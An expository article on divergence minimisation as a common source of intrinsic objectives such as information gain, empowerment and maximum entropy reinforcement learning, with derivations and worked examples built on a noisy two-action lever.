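# Divergence minimization as a common source of empowerment and information gain

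## Divergence, mutual information, information gain and empowerment

Divergence minimization, as an account of agents, is the proposal that perception and action both reduce the mismatch between the probability distribution of what actually happens to an agent and a target distribution, which describes what the agent expects or prefers. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a computer program. Perception reduces the mismatch by revising the agent's beliefs, and action reduces it by changing what the agent senses next. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) developed the proposal for machine learning in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*. They started from the free energy principle, a theory of brains and other self-maintaining systems from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of their co-authors.

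Researchers have long looked for intrinsic motivations, meaning rewards that an agent can compute from its own experience without being set a task. Information gain rewards an agent for learning about the world, empowerment rewards it for having influence over the world, and skill discovery rewards it for acquiring a repertoire of behaviours that an observer could tell apart. Each came with its own formula and rationale, but Hafner and colleagues derive all three as terms of a single divergence. Other authors start from different divergences, and some doubt that such derivations explain anything. Judging the dispute requires the formulas, which come from information theory, the mathematics of communication over noisy channels that Claude Shannon published in 1948.

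### Entropy and divergence

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable x with distribution p(x) it is

H(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, ten equally likely outcomes have 3.32 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The quantity −log₂ p(x) is the surprise of a single outcome, or the length of the codeword that an ideal code would give it, and entropy is the average of that length. The conditional entropy H(x|y) is the uncertainty about x that remains, on average, once y is known. (Much of the literature uses natural logarithms and counts in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

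The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same outcomes. Write p for the actual distribution and τ for the target:

KL[p ‖ τ] = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/τ(x)) = E[−log₂ τ(x)] − H(x),

where E is an average under p. It counts the extra bits per outcome that someone needs who encodes events from p with a code designed for τ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree everywhere. The right-hand form shows that there are two ways to make it smaller. One is to produce outcomes to which τ gives high probability. The other is to produce varied outcomes, since the entropy enters with a minus sign.

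The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose the target makes two outcomes equally likely and the agent produces the first every time. The divergence from actual to target is then 1 bit, but the divergence from target to actual is infinite, because it averages over the target, which puts half its weight on an outcome that never happens. Hafner and colleagues measure from actual to target, as is usual in approximate inference. In that direction, the divergence stays finite if the agent only neglects outcomes the target allows, but becomes infinite if the agent produces one the target rules out. This direction is also practical because an agent can estimate an average under the actual distribution from samples of what happens to it.

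### Mutual information and a bound on it

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. Let x stand for an agent's inputs, everything it senses, and z for its latents, which are the remaining variables in the system, such as its beliefs or its actions. Then

I(x; z) = H(x) − H(x|z) = H(z) − H(z|x) = KL[p(x, z) ‖ p(x) p(z)].

The first two expressions show that mutual information is symmetric, so inputs carry as much information about latents as latents carry about inputs. The third shows that it is a KL divergence, from the joint distribution to what that distribution would be if the two variables were independent. A theory built on divergence may therefore contain informational quantities without anyone adding them explicitly.

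Computing mutual information takes a conditional distribution that an agent rarely has. A robot can log its actions and its camera images, but the log does not hand it the true probability of each action given each image. David Barber and Felix Agakov's remedy, from 2003, is to put a model τ(z|x) in the place of the true p(z|x):

I(x; z) = E[log₂ p(z|x) − log₂ p(z)]

= E[log₂ τ(z|x) − log₂ p(z)] + E KL[p(z|x) ‖ τ(z|x)] ≥ E[log₂ τ(z|x) − log₂ p(z)].

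The second line adds and subtracts log₂ τ(z|x), then drops a divergence that cannot be negative. This leaves the information bound, which is lower than the true mutual information by exactly the model's average error, so improving the model tightens the bound. The same steps work with a model of inputs given latents. A bad enough model can make the bound negative, even though mutual information is never negative.

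### A lever with one noisy action

In the running example, an agent faces a lever with two actions and two outcomes. Action 0 always gives outcome 0. Action 1 gives outcome 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent chooses action 1 with probability θ. How much information does the outcome x carry about the action a?

Outcome 1 requires action 1 and then an even chance, so its probability is θ/2. Before anyone knows the action, the uncertainty about the outcome is therefore h(θ/2), where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q) is the binary entropy, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. Once the action is known, action 0 leaves no uncertainty and action 1 leaves a full bit. Since the agent takes action 1 a fraction θ of the time, the average left over is θ bits. Subtracting,

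I(a; x) = h(θ/2) − θ.

The mutual information peaks where its slope, ½ log₂((1 − θ/2)/(θ/2)) − 1, is zero. This happens when (1 − θ/2)/(θ/2) = 4, so θ/2 = 1/5 and θ = 0.4. The mutual information there is h(0.2) − 0.4 = 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits. If the agent chooses each action with probability 1/2, the mutual information is slightly lower, h(0.25) − 0.5 = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

| θ | Uncertainty about the outcome, h(θ/2) | Left once the action is known | Mutual information |
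|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.469 | 0.2 | 0.269 |
| 0.4 | 0.722 | 0.4 | 0.322 |
| 0.5 | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 0.8 | 0.971 | 0.8 | 0.171 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the agent always takes action 1 and sees two equally likely outcomes. The outcomes are as unpredictable as possible, but they carry no information about the agent's action because the action never varies. Variety in the inputs is different from the information they carry about actions, so an objective that rewards one need not reward the other.

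The lever also illustrates the information bound. For the fair-coin agent, a rough model of the action given the outcome might assign probability 1 to action 1 after outcome 1, and even odds to the two actions after outcome 0. The bound is then 0.25 bits. The correct odds after outcome 0 are two to one in favour of action 0, and a model with those odds would raise the bound to the full 0.311 bits. A model that assigned probability 1 to action 0 after outcome 0 would send the bound to minus infinity, because action 1 sometimes produces outcome 0 too.

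### Information gain

Now let the unknown be some feature of the world. An agent has a belief p(w) about a hidden quantity w, such as the parameters of its model of the environment, and it is about to receive an input x. The expected information gain is the average distance its belief will move:

E KL[p(w|x) ‖ p(w)] = H(w) − H(w|x) = I(w; x).

Hafner and colleagues credit the measure to Dennis Lindley, a statistician who used it in 1956 to assess the value of an experiment before running it. An agent that seeks information gain picks the action whose result it expects to be most informative about w.

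Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the lever works as described or has jammed, in which case both actions always give outcome 0. The agent learns nothing from action 0. Action 1 gives outcome 1 a quarter of the time, which shows that the lever works and moves the agent's belief by 1 bit. The rest of the time it gives outcome 0, which lowers the probability of a working lever from a half to a third, a move of 0.082 bits. The average is 0.25 + 0.061 = 0.311 bits. This matches the fair-coin figure because the formula is the same, with a hidden fact in place of the choice of action, and the outcome depends on whether the lever works in the same way as it depended on the action before.

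### Empowerment, potential and realised

Empowerment concerns the choice. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a measure of how good a situation is that would apply to any creature with sensors and actuators. Sugar around a bacterium, status in a troop of chimpanzees and money in the bank all seemed to them to be worth having for one reason, that they leave more options. They treated the path from actions to later sensations as a communication channel and defined empowerment as its capacity, the largest mutual information that any distribution over actions can achieve:

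empowerment = max over p(a) of I(a; x).

The variable a may be a single action or a sequence of n actions, and x is what the agent senses afterwards. Capacity depends only on the channel, whereas the mutual information being maximized also depends on how the sender behaves. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish cause from effect. Klyubin and colleagues regard capacity as a causal quantity because it presupposes that someone can set the input freely. The lever's empowerment is 0.322 bits.

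When every action has a single definite result, the maximum reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their survey *Empowerment*. On an open grid, where an agent can step in four directions or stay put, it can reach 5 cells in one move and 61 in five, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits over one move and 5.93 over five. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, add a box that the agent can push. Near the box, five-step empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now control the box's position as well as its own. If the agent cannot sense the box, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. Empowerment counts only influence that the agent can perceive, so it depends heavily on the choice of sensor. *All Else Being Equal* is open about this dependence, which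 the measure is meant to have.

The capacity of a noisy channel such as the lever is harder to compute. The standard method, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, starts with equal weights on all actions. For each action, it computes the KL divergence from that action's outcome distribution to the average outcome distribution and multiplies the action's weight by the exponential of that divergence. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and repeats. On the lever, θ goes from 0.5 to 0.464 to 0.441 and converges to 0.4, where the divergence is 0.322 bits for both actions, which is the capacity.

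An agent's empowerment depends on what it knows about its state and whether it can respond to feedback. If two rooms have light switches with opposite wiring, an agent that knows which room it is in has 1 bit of empowerment over the light, while one that does not know has none, because the light is equally likely to be on or off whichever way it flips the switch. Salge and colleagues note that averaging over states the agent cannot tell apart never raises empowerment and often lowers it. Most calculations are open-loop, with the whole action sequence fixed in advance. Letting later actions depend on what the agent sees along the way (closed-loop) can raise empowerment but never lower it, since the agent can still choose a fixed sequence.

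Empowerment does not depend on what the agent actually does. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv describe the measurement as removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell that remains. The maximising distribution, which *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls a probing policy, is used only to score the state. An agent that acts on empowerment in this sense moves toward states with high scores, but once there it has no reason to follow that distribution, for example by jiggling the lever with probability 0.4.

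Realised empowerment is the mutual information between actions and later inputs under the policy the agent actually follows. Empowerment is the maximum over all candidate policies, including that one, so realised empowerment can never exceed it but can be much lower. For example, an agent that likes outcome 0 and always takes action 0 has zero realised empowerment at a lever whose empowerment is 0.322 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves the corresponding inequality for a person acting alongside a robot, with feedback allowed, and stresses that the maximising policy is not a prediction of the person's behaviour.

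Hafner and colleagues describe the two versions of empowerment as keeping your options open and using them. For the second they cite *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), but there Salge, Glackin and Polani define empowerment as the capacity and stress that the agent only works out how it could affect the world. The term therefore covers two quantities, and the difference matters for any unification. A divergence evaluated under the actual distribution can contain the realised quantity as a term, but the capacity involves a maximisation over policies the agent may never adopt, which has to be introduced separately.

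Realised empowerment is also the quantity that learning systems can estimate. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to train a model q to infer the action from the states before and after it, and to reward the agent with log q(action | before, after) − log π(action | before), where π is the agent's policy. By the information bound, the average reward is at most the realised empowerment, which is at most the empowerment. For the fair-coin agent with the rough model above, these three quantities are 0.25, 0.311 and 0.322 respectively. One could equally model the resulting states, but Belikov models actions because usually only a few could have caused a given transition, whereas a great many next states may be possible from the current one.

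Information gain and empowerment behave differently once the agent has learned its world. When it knows for certain that the lever works, pulling it yields no further information gain about that question, but the lever's empowerment stays at 0.322 bits. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment is not designed to explore, and that poor knowledge of its surroundings is not a problem, by that measure, for an agent with high empowerment. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) object that information gain rewards resolving any uncertainty, including uncertainty about things the agent could never use.

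### Two older uses of divergence

Researchers were minimising KL divergences for perception and for action separately well before anyone proposed to do both at once.

The perceptual use is variational inference. An agent has a model with a prior τ(z) over hidden causes and a likelihood τ(x|z) for the inputs those causes produce. Having seen a particular input x, it would like the posterior τ(z|x), its belief about the causes in the light of the input, but for most interesting models the exact calculation is out of reach. So it picks a manageable family of beliefs p(z|x) and looks for the member with the smallest divergence to the posterior. It cannot compute that divergence directly either. What it can compute is the variational free energy,

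F = KL[p(z|x) ‖ τ(z)] − E[log τ(x|z)] = KL[p(z|x) ‖ τ(z|x)] − log τ(x).

The first expression uses only the prior and the likelihood. Its two parts are complexity, or how far the belief has moved from the prior, and inaccuracy, or how badly the believed causes account for the input. The second expression shows why the procedure works: log τ(x) does not depend on the belief, so lowering F brings the belief closer to the posterior. (Hafner and colleagues print that last term with a plus sign, evidently a slip.)

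Suppose someone else pulls the lever, choosing each action with equal probability, and the agent sees outcome 0. If the agent keeps its belief at even odds, complexity is zero and inaccuracy is 0.5 bits. Certainty that action 0 was chosen has 1 bit of complexity and no inaccuracy. The correct belief, two to one in favor of action 0, has the lowest possible free energy, 0.415 bits, which equals the surprise of the outcome under the model.

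The use for action is KL control, which Hafner and colleagues trace to Emanuel Todorov and to Bert Kappen and his colleagues in 2008 and 2009. Here there is no hidden cause to infer, and the agent can influence x, the whole sequence of its inputs. A reward r(x) becomes a target distribution by exponentiation, τ(x) = exp(r(x))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In nats,

KL[p(x) ‖ τ(x)] = −E[r(x)] − H(x) + ln Z.

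In Kappen's version, as Hafner and colleagues present it, minimising the divergence therefore means earning reward while keeping the inputs varied. In Todorov's version, the target also contains a factor for the passive dynamics, which describe what would happen if the agent did not intervene. The entropy term then becomes a penalty for departing from those dynamics.

The entropy term changes what the agent does. If outcome 0 has a reward of ln 3 and outcome 1 has a reward of zero, the target is three to one in favour of outcome 0. An agent that only maximised expected reward would take action 0 every time, and its divergence from the target would be 0.415 bits. The KL controller sets θ to 0.5, which produces outcome 0 three quarters of the time and brings the divergence to zero.

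Variational inference adjusts beliefs about inputs that the agent cannot change, while KL control adjusts inputs without using beliefs about hidden causes. Hafner and colleagues' joint divergence covers both inputs and latents, and its single target serves as both the agent's model and its preferences.

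## The case for one divergence shared by perception and action

New kinds of learning agent often start from a new objective function, the quantity that training increases or decreases. In November 2025, Hafner told TalkRL, a podcast on reinforcement learning (training agents by trial and error with rewards), that he had wanted to know what the space of possible objectives looks like, so that researchers would not have to search it blindly. He began the work as a master's student co-supervised by Friston. He presented an answer at a workshop in 2020 with Ortega, Jimmy Ba, Thomas Parr, Friston and Nicolas Heess, and they revised it in 2022.

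### One quantity, split two ways

The agent minimises the joint divergence

KL[p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)]

by adjusting whatever parts of the actual distribution it controls, such as its policy and its beliefs. Other parts, such as the mechanism of a lever, are beyond its control, and it may not know them. Hafner and colleagues count two assumptions behind divergence minimisation in general, that the agent optimises an objective and that it represents uncertainty with random variables. Choosing the KL divergence is a further assumption, and they expect other divergences to produce other families of objectives.

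The joint divergence is the average of log p(x, z) − log τ(x, z), and any joint distribution factorises in two orders. Write p(x, z) as p(x) p(z|x) and τ(x, z) as τ(z) τ(x|z), then put the two distributions over latents together:

KL[p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)] = E KL[p(z|x) ‖ τ(z)] − E[log τ(x|z) − log p(x)].

The divergence on the right measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from the latents that the target favours. The subtracted part is the information bound from Barber and Agakov, with τ(x|z) as the model of inputs given latents. Swapping both orders gives

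KL[p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)] = E KL[p(x|z) ‖ τ(x)] − E[log τ(z|x) − log p(z)].

In this version, the preferences concern inputs, and the bound measures how well the target can recover the latents from those inputs. The divergence is the control term, which resembles KL control except that the inputs depend on latents through the policy. The version with latent preferences reduces to variational inference when the agent cannot influence its inputs, because log p(x) is then constant and dropping it leaves the variational free energy.

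Both equations are exact, which the lever makes easy to check. Someone else pulls it, choosing each action with equal probability, and the latent z is the watching agent's guess at the action. The target is a correct model of this arrangement. After outcome 1, the agent knows that the person took action 1. After outcome 0, it might lazily keep even odds or reach the correct odds of two to one in favour of action 0. In bits:

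| Belief after outcome 0 | Latent preferences − information bound | Input preferences − information bound | Joint divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 0.2500 − 0.1863 | 0.2044 − 0.1407 | 0.0637 |
| Two to one | 0.3113 − 0.3113 | 0.3113 − 0.3113 | 0 |

The better belief carries more information about what happened. It also incurs a larger penalty because it departs further from the prior, but the information grows faster than the penalty. With the correct belief, the two cancel. The agent minimises the difference between them, so neither is a reward on its own.

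The subtracted part can be read as a reward for information only if the target is expressive, meaning that it can represent how inputs and latents depend on each other. A factorised target treats them as independent, so τ(z|x) equals τ(z) and the bound can never rise above zero. When the target is, for example, a neural network that learns the dependence, the bound tightens as the network improves.

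In the 2025 interview, Hafner described the two parts as two kinds of objective. Rewards, regularisers and architectural biases are static and domain-specific, and he sees nothing mathematically profound in them. The information terms are adaptive, and an agent could pursue them in any environment. He would identify an agent's possible unsupervised objectives by asking which of its variables could share information with its inputs.

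### The same target as model and preference

Hafner and colleagues argue that the target distribution τ can serve as either a model of how things are or a preference for how they should be, depending on what the agent can change. If the agent's inputs come from a fixed dataset, only its beliefs can change, and minimising the joint divergence is exactly variational inference with τ as the model. If the agent can influence its inputs, the same minimisation moves them toward what τ makes probable, so τ acts as a preference. When the agent succeeds, τ also becomes a more accurate model, because the world matches it more closely.

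A third grouping shows the division of labour:

KL[p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)] = KL[p(x) ‖ τ(x)] + E KL[p(z|x) ‖ τ(z|x)].

Here τ(x) is the distribution of inputs that the target implies after summing over the latents. Only action can change the mismatch between actual and preferred inputs. Perception reduces the remaining term, the gap between the agent's beliefs and the posterior under its model. Because that gap is never negative, the joint divergence is an upper bound on the mismatch in inputs. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) points this out and calls the joint divergence a reasonable proxy. The proxy is imperfect because an agent with poor beliefs can lower the joint divergence by improving those beliefs while its inputs stay as far from the preferred ones as before.

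If the person at the lever always takes action 1, outcomes 0 and 1 are equally likely, but the target gives outcome 0 a probability of 3/4. As long as the target stays the same, no belief the watching agent could form would bring the joint divergence below 0.208 bits. If the agent takes over the lever and chooses each action with probability 1/2, the divergence falls to zero. The agent is then using the target, which had been its model of someone else's behaviour, as a standard for its own.

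Perception and action therefore form a cycle in which inputs change an agent's beliefs, and the agent acts on those beliefs in ways that change its inputs. Hafner and colleagues trace the idea that perception is inference to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century. Their idea of expressing preferences as a model comes from active inference, Friston's theory of how agents put the free energy principle into practice.

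To specify a task, a designer can multiply the model by a reward factor, exp(r(x)), as in KL control. If the target is only the reward factor, with no model of latents, minimizing the divergence gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Past and future inputs

An agent partway through its life has received some inputs, x⁻, which it can only interpret, and has yet to receive others, x⁺, which it can still influence. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) introduces control with these future inputs. Their distribution depends on the agent's actions, so the agent can act on its preferences about them.

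To separate the two periods, Hafner and colleagues insert the agent's present belief, p(z|x⁻), as a halfway point between what it believed before any input and what it will believe after all of them:

E[log τ(z|x) − log p(z)]

= E[log τ(z|x) − log p(z|x⁻)] + E[log p(z|x⁻) − log p(z)]

≥ E[log τ(z|x) − log p(z|x⁻)] + E[log τ(z|x⁻) − log p(z)].

The equality adds and subtracts the same quantity. The inequality repeats the Barber-Agakov step, replacing the agent's belief with the model's posterior in the last bracket. This leaves one bound on the information that future inputs will add and another on the information that past inputs have supplied.

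Substitute this into the version of the joint divergence with input preferences, and split the control term by time as well. The terms about the past then make up a joint divergence of their own, over x⁻ and z, which one can rewrite with latent preferences. The result is

KL[p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)] ≤

E KL[p(z|x⁻) ‖ τ(z)] (complexity)

− E[log τ(x⁻|z) − log p(x⁻)] (accuracy)

\+ E KL[p(x⁺|x⁻, z) ‖ τ(x⁺|x⁻)] (control)

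− E[log τ(z|x) − log p(z|x⁻)] (exploration).

The complexity term keeps the agent's present belief close to its prior, and the accuracy term favors latents from which the model could reconstruct past inputs. Together they are the variational free energy, since log p(x⁻) is constant once those inputs have arrived. Many image models learn by reconstructing pictures from a compressed code, and Hafner and colleagues treat them as examples of the accuracy term. Stating the bound in terms of latents instead leads to contrastive learning, where a network learns to match each input with its own code among many wrong ones.

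The control term draws future inputs toward the inputs that the target prefers, given what has happened so far. Any task reward enters here.

The exploration term rewards futures in which the agent learns more about its latents. At the lever that may have jammed, it favours action 1. The agent has to estimate both future terms, and Hafner and colleagues suggest doing this by planning with a learned world model, trying out the current policy or replaying old experience. When the latents are actions or skills, exploration means exerting influence. These latents have no past terms because the agent already knows what it did.

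Standard Bayesian practice leaves out the terms about the future by assuming that future inputs will follow the model. This assumption is reasonable for someone filtering a signal they cannot affect. But Hafner and colleagues observe that if an agent assumed the same about inputs it could influence, it would have no need to intervene.

In the inequality, the sum of the four terms exceeds the joint divergence by E KL[p(z|x⁻) ‖ τ(z|x⁻)], the error in the agent's present belief. Systems that separately train their representations on past data and their policies on future reward therefore optimise only an upper bound on the joint divergence. Hafner and colleagues see promise in minimising the joint divergence end to end, so that representations also develop to support later actions.

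### Variables that the agent sets itself

An agent that puts actions into the same joint distribution as hidden facts about the world can mistake its own choices for evidence about those facts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An agent watches an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. From this it learns a correct probabilistic model, in which the prize is always in the box the expert opens. The agent then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It samples an action from its model, which gives each box a probability of 1/2, and opens box 1. If it updates on that action as it would on the expert's, it becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize. It would have become equally certain about box 2 if it had opened that one instead.

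The mistake is to treat a choice as evidence about something that had no influence on it. The prize's location, w, determined what the expert did but not what the agent did. Judea Pearl's calculus of causation marks the difference by writing do(a) for an action that someone sets from outside. After the agent opens the box and sees the contents o, the two ways of updating are

p(w|a, o) ∝ p(w) p(a|w) p(o|w, a) and p(w|do(a), o) ∝ p(w) p(o|w, a).

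The version with do(a) leaves out p(a|w), the evidence from the choice itself. Until the box is open, the agent's belief about w and its expectation of a prize both stay at even odds. It can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) describes such interventions as tags that a subject uses to mark events as its own.

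Reinforcement learning usually avoids the trap because, as Ortega and colleagues explain, its practitioners treat an action as an index that selects a distribution over outcomes, rather than as a random variable with causes of its own. In the joint divergence, actions and skills are random variables, so the rule is necessary. Once the agent has acted or committed to a skill, Hafner and colleagues condition the remaining terms on do(z⁻), where z⁻ denotes the latents already settled, and keep only the unsettled latents as variables. They omit this step from their notation, so anyone who implements the formulas literally could reproduce the delusion. Applying the rule also requires knowing the causal structure. For example, if opening a box decided where the prize went, the choice of box would be informative about the prize's location.

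An agent that follows the expert's policy while treating its own past actions as interventions is using Thompson sampling, which means it draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Ortega and Daniel Braun derived this procedure in 2010 from a KL divergence in the opposite direction to the one Hafner and colleagues use. Ortega and Braun's direction treats perception and action as exact inference. Hafner and colleagues chose theirs so that they could also cover models for which exact inference is infeasible.

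### Every representation should come with exploration

The first recommendation from Hafner and colleagues is to give every learned representation a matching exploration term, because future inputs become past inputs as time passes. An agent that learns the parameters of a world model adjusts its beliefs when an input arrives, to extract as much information from it as it can. If the agent gave no weight to that information when deciding which inputs to seek, its objective has changed over time. Hafner and colleagues criticize SLAC, a 2019 agent that combines representation learning with control, for leaving out the information still to come.

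On this account, reconstruction and information gain belong to the same objective, which also affects what an agent should explore. Information gain favours diverse inputs that the agent can learn to predict, which reduces its reconstruction error later on. Inputs that the agent predicts badly are not necessarily worth exploring, because noise that no model could predict would produce large errors but little information.

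Experience with trained agents gives the recommendation some support. In an earlier interview with TalkRL, Hafner recalled problems with Director, an agent in which one policy sets goals and another learns to reach them. An early version without an exploration bonus happened to see green walls first in a simulated maze, so it practised going to green walls, and its memory filled up with more of them. Hafner argued that learning to influence the world from narrow data works against exploration. The episode shows that one agent needed some bonus for novelty, but not that the bonus has to be the term from the joint divergence.

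The argument from consistency also applies only to someone who regards learning about the world as part of the agent's objective throughout its life. A designer who trains representations only because they help earn rewards can use the same standard, usefulness for the task, to value information both before and after it arrives.

### Niches, and rewards as an option

The other recommendation is to give agents expressive world models. It rests on the distribution τ(x), which averages the model's predictions over all its latents and parameters. This is the marginal likelihood, a measure of how well a whole class of models predicts a sequence of inputs. An agent that minimises the joint divergence seeks inputs in proportion to their probability under τ(x), as far as its environment allows. Hafner and colleagues call the resulting equilibrium a niche, by analogy with ecology, because the agent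 can predict what happens to it there and can stay despite outside disturbances.

Suppose a model gives four rooms target probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An agent that only minimised surprise would always stay in the first room. Its surprise would be 1 bit per visit, and its divergence from the target would also be 1 bit. An agent that matched the target would visit all four rooms in proportion to their probabilities. Its average surprise would be higher, at 1.75 bits, but its divergence would be zero. Matching the target therefore answers an old objection to surprise minimisation, that it would keep an agent somewhere dull and predictable. A more flexible model might handle all four rooms equally well and give each a probability of 1/4, and the matching agent would then divide its time evenly. Because probabilities sum to one, this model must give the first room less probability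 than before, and the agent's niche grows as the model spreads its probability over more kinds of experience.

The reply works only if the agent can change how varied its inputs are. Hafner and colleagues concede that in a deterministic environment, or one where the noise is the same everywhere, the entropy of the inputs is constant and matching the target reduces to minimising surprise. This holds only if the agent also acts deterministically, since an agent that chose its room at random could still vary its inputs. In such environments they rely on the information gain terms to keep the agent from settling somewhere dull.

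*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* concludes from its account of large niches that task rewards become optional. An agent with an expressive world model would explore its surroundings, come to understand them and occupy as much of them as it could, without a designer specifying a task. This argument supports expecting broad competence, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to do any particular thing a person wants. A designer can still use the reward factor for that.

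The paper reports no experiments. Hafner and colleagues describe their findings as conceptual and cite earlier methods that worked in practice and can be derived from their framework. Those successes show that individual terms of the joint divergence can be useful, but most of the methods use only some of the terms, so they do not test the divergence as a whole. The claim about niches has even less support, and Hafner and colleagues leave to future work the hypothesis that intelligent agents use especially expressive models as targets.

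In 2025, Hafner considered the framework's mathematics finished but not its engineering. The expected information between a model's parameters and future inputs is intractable in general, so designers need approximations, and he thought it too early to build some of these objectives into frontier models. His Dreamer 4 agent, which finds diamonds in the game Minecraft, learned from a fixed set of 2,500 hours of human play and from rewards for events in the game. It shows how much a powerful world model can help an agent, but not whether such an agent could do without rewards. Hafner expects that agents will later explore and learn to influence the world by themselves before designers fine-tune them with a specific reward.

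Hafner and colleagues also recommend deriving any new objective from the joint divergence by first choosing the latents and the target. This makes the agent's preferences explicit and shows which intrinsic terms it needs to satisfy them.

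## How the choice of variables and target yields each objective

Different researchers developed maximum entropy reinforcement learning, empowerment, skill discovery and information gain with different aims. Hafner and colleagues obtain a version of each from the joint divergence by changing which variables count as latents and how the target connects them to the inputs. In each case, they write the actual distribution p and the target τ as products of factors, average log p − log τ, cancel any factor that appears in both, and group the rest.

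When an agent acts over many time steps, p(x|a) is the product of the environment's probabilities at each step, and π(a|x) is the product of the policy's. Each probability depends only on what happened before that step.

### Actions with a factorised target

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn reward while keeping its actions as random as possible. A well-known method of this kind is SAC, or soft actor-critic, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018. The latents are the agent's own actions:

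actual: p(x, a) = p(x|a) π(a|x)

target: τ(x, a) = exp(r(x)) p(x|a) τ(a) / Z.

The factor τ(a) is an action prior, which describes how the agent would act by default, and Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. The environment's dynamics, p(x|a), appear in both distributions and cancel. In nats, this leaves

KL[p(x, a) ‖ τ(x, a)] = E KL[π(a|x) ‖ τ(a)] − E[r(x)] + ln Z.

With a uniform prior, the first term equals a constant minus the entropy of the agent's actions, so the agent maximises reward plus action entropy. A designer can also choose a prior based on habits from earlier tasks, and the agent is then penalised for departing from them.

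Suppose again that outcome 0 of the lever has a reward of ln 3 and outcome 1 has none. The expected reward is 1.10 nats for action 0 and 0.55 for action 1. The best policy weights each action by the exponential of its expected reward, which gives weights of 3 and 1.73, so θ is 0.37. A pure reward maximiser would set θ to 0. The KL controller would set it to 0.5, because its objective contains the entropy of its inputs rather than of its actions.

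No term in this objective rewards information between actions and inputs, because the target copies the dynamics and they cancel. The agent is therefore neither rewarded nor penalised for this information. Hafner and colleagues say the term is missing because the target is factorised, but only the reward factor and the action prior fit that description. The copied dynamics make inputs depend on actions under the target too. The agent with θ at 0.37 has a realised empowerment of 0.321 bits, almost the most the lever allows, but this is a coincidence of the chosen rewards.

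A target that really factorises has a different effect. Drop the dynamics, so that the target is just τ(x) τ(a), and the divergence becomes

KL[p(x, a) ‖ τ(x) τ(a)] = KL[p(x) ‖ τ(x)] + KL[p(a) ‖ τ(a)] + I(x; a).

Mutual information now adds to the divergence. On a poster about the framework, Hafner and colleagues describe agents with factorised targets as minimising mutual information. In the lever example, if the target makes outcome 0 three times as likely as outcome 1 and the two actions equally likely, an agent that chooses its action by tossing a fair coin matches both preferences exactly. Its divergence is still 0.311 bits, because its actions affect the outcome but actions and outcomes are independent under the target. Raising θ to 0.54 makes the match slightly worse but lowers the total divergence to 0.308 bits.

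Hafner and colleagues nevertheless see a reason to drop the dynamics from the target. When the target includes them, the agent explores only by varying its actions, and its preferences over inputs mix the reward with whatever the environment tends to produce. Dropping them makes the agent seek varied inputs too, and its inputs should then approach a distribution proportional to the exponentiated reward. In the lever example they come close, with outcome 1 occurring 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent that the reward alone would give.

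### Actions with a reverse predictor

For empowerment, the actual distribution stays as it was and the target changes. It now contains a reverse predictor, τ(a|x), which guesses the agent's actions from the inputs that preceded and followed them:

actual: p(x, a) = p(a) p(x|a)

target: τ(x, a) = τ(x) τ(a|x).

Here p(a) is the overall probability of a sequence of actions, whatever the inputs turn out to be. Hafner and colleagues make the input preferences τ(x) uniform, though a designer could include a reward factor. Grouping the terms gives

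KL[p(x, a) ‖ τ(x, a)] = E KL[p(x|a) ‖ τ(x)] − E[log τ(a|x) − log p(a)].

The subtracted part is the information bound for actions, which Hafner and colleagues call "generalized empowerment". It is high when the agent acts in many different ways and the reverse predictor can still recover those actions from the inputs. They compare it to sending messages, with the agent's choice of actions as the source, the environment as a noisy channel, and the reverse predictor as the decoder.

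For the fair-coin agent with a uniform preference over the two outcomes, the control term is 0.5 bits. This is the average of 1 bit for action 0, whose outcome is certain, and 0 bits for action 1, which gives even odds. With a perfect reverse predictor, generalized empowerment is 0.311 bits and the divergence is 0.189 bits. With the rough predictor, which gives the two actions even odds after outcome 0, generalized empowerment falls to 0.25 bits and the divergence rises to 0.25 bits.

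The predictor is usually a neural network that learns from the agent's experience, so part of the target changes during training. The predictor does not specify which action should accompany which input. It learns whatever relation the environment creates, and the agent scores well as long as that relation is clear.

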